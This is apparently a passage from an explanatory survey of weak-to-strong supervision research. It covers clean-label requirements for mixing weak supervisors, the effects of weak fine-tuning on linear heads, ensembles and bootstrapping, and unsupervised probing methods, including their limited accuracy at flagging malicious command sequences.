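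Li and Cai study how many clean labels it takes to choose a mixture of several supervisors. A linear student trained on a weighted average of the supervisors' labels equals the same weighted average of the students trained on each supervisor separately. Clean labels are therefore needed only to determine how the truth relates to the differences between those students. With m supervisors, these differences span at most m − 1 dimensions, which is 4 for five supervisors, even if the representation has 4,096 coordinates. Li and Cai prove that the number of clean labels needed grows with the part of these dimensions that other information leaves unresolved, and that no method can do better in the worst case. Knowing exactly how the supervisors were trained can reduce that part.

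Deciding whether one supervisor will help at all can take even fewer clean labels. The gain depends on one unknown, the average product of the truth and the part of the supervisor's labels that the student fails to fit. In Li and Cai's pair of indistinguishable worlds, this product is 0.5 or 1.5 on every input in one world, and −0.5 or −1.5 in the other, so one exact clean label on any input is enough to distinguish them. In general, labels are noisy and the product varies, so the number of clean labels needed depends on how close the gain is to zero.

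According to Li and Cai, combining weak supervisors with clean labels beats every method that uses the clean labels alone when there are few clean labels relative to the complexity of the task and the best mixture of supervisors captures most of the truth. No mixture can remove an error that every supervisor makes. If the selected student keeps making the same mistakes on new clean examples, the problem lies with the whole set of supervisors.

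Fine-tuning a model on weak labels can also improve a head that is then trained on correct labels. In the 2023 experiments, this step raised the head's accuracy from 72% to 78%, closing 60% of the gap to full fine-tuning on correct labels. The head was also noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned student's own answers. Burns and colleagues connect this to a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that fine-tuning on biased labels can leave a network with very biased outputs but a strong linear representation of the correct concept.

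That experiment shows that weak fine-tuning can make the truth easier to read, but it doesn't show how few clean labels are needed to read it. It also relies on the weak labels strengthening the concept and not only the supervisor's errors. A direct test of this is to train one head on clean labels before the fine-tuning and another after it, then compare them on clean examples that neither has seen.

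### Combining supervisors and methods

Several supervisors can help if they make different mistakes. If three supervisors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. A student can do better than this if its representation contains the truth. Suppose h contains c × y and all three supervisors' answers, and the training label is the average of those answers. With c = 2, the student corrects the cases in which exactly two supervisors are wrong whenever λ is above 0.47. With a single supervisor, λ must be above 1.83 for the student to correct the supervisor's errors. The student with three supervisors is then right on at least 99.2% of inputs, because all three are wrong on only 0.8%.

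This advantage disappears if all three supervisors always give the same wrong answers. Their average is then identical to s, and only clean labels or a supervisor with different sources of error can reveal the mistakes.

*EnsemW2S* (2024) applies the idea to text generation. It trains several weak models on human-level examples and combines their predictions token by token to supervise a stronger one. It reports significant improvements, including on data unlike the training data. Burns and colleagues instead tried bootstrapping with a chain of progressively larger models. This improved results on chess puzzles, especially for the largest students, but helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on the reward-model data. Bootstrapping also doesn't protect against a mistake that every student in the chain can copy.

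Choosing supervisors by their accuracy can also increase the error the student inherits. In one example, two supervisors have uncorrelated errors. Supervisor A has a squared error of 0.5, all of which a linear head can express. Supervisor B has a squared error of 2.1, but a linear head can express only 0.1 of it. Weighting the two for the most accurate combined label gives A about 81% of the weight, and the student inherits an error of 0.33. The weights that minimize the student's inherited error give B about 83% and reduce that error to 0.083. Li and Cai show that the excess error from accuracy-based weighting can be arbitrarily large relative to the lowest achievable inherited error, because the weights depend on errors that the student would filter out.

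Canavan and colleagues tried combining methods that don't use weak labels. One combination trained a head on the contrast-consistent search objective for the target task while also fitting correct labels on an easier task. Others were ensembles of up to 256 random directions or principal components, each weighted by its agreement with the rest of the ensemble or its accuracy on the easier task. The researchers hoped the unsupervised part would find features relevant to the target task and the easier task's labels would exclude the irrelevant ones.

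The PCA ensembles were not misled by political stance, but their weighting methods rely on assumptions. Weighting by agreement assumes that most of the directions point towards the truth, and weighting by accuracy on an easy task assumes that the same directions work on the harder one. If a feature stronger than truth dominates the ensemble, agreement among its members will reflect that feature instead.

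The combined methods also did poorly at detecting malicious sequences of computer commands when 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe. None reached an AUROC above 0.75. A head trained only on simple number comparisons scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. With the larger model, adding the unsupervised objective therefore gave worse results than using the easy labels alone, and a developer without clean examples of malicious commands could not have checked this directly.
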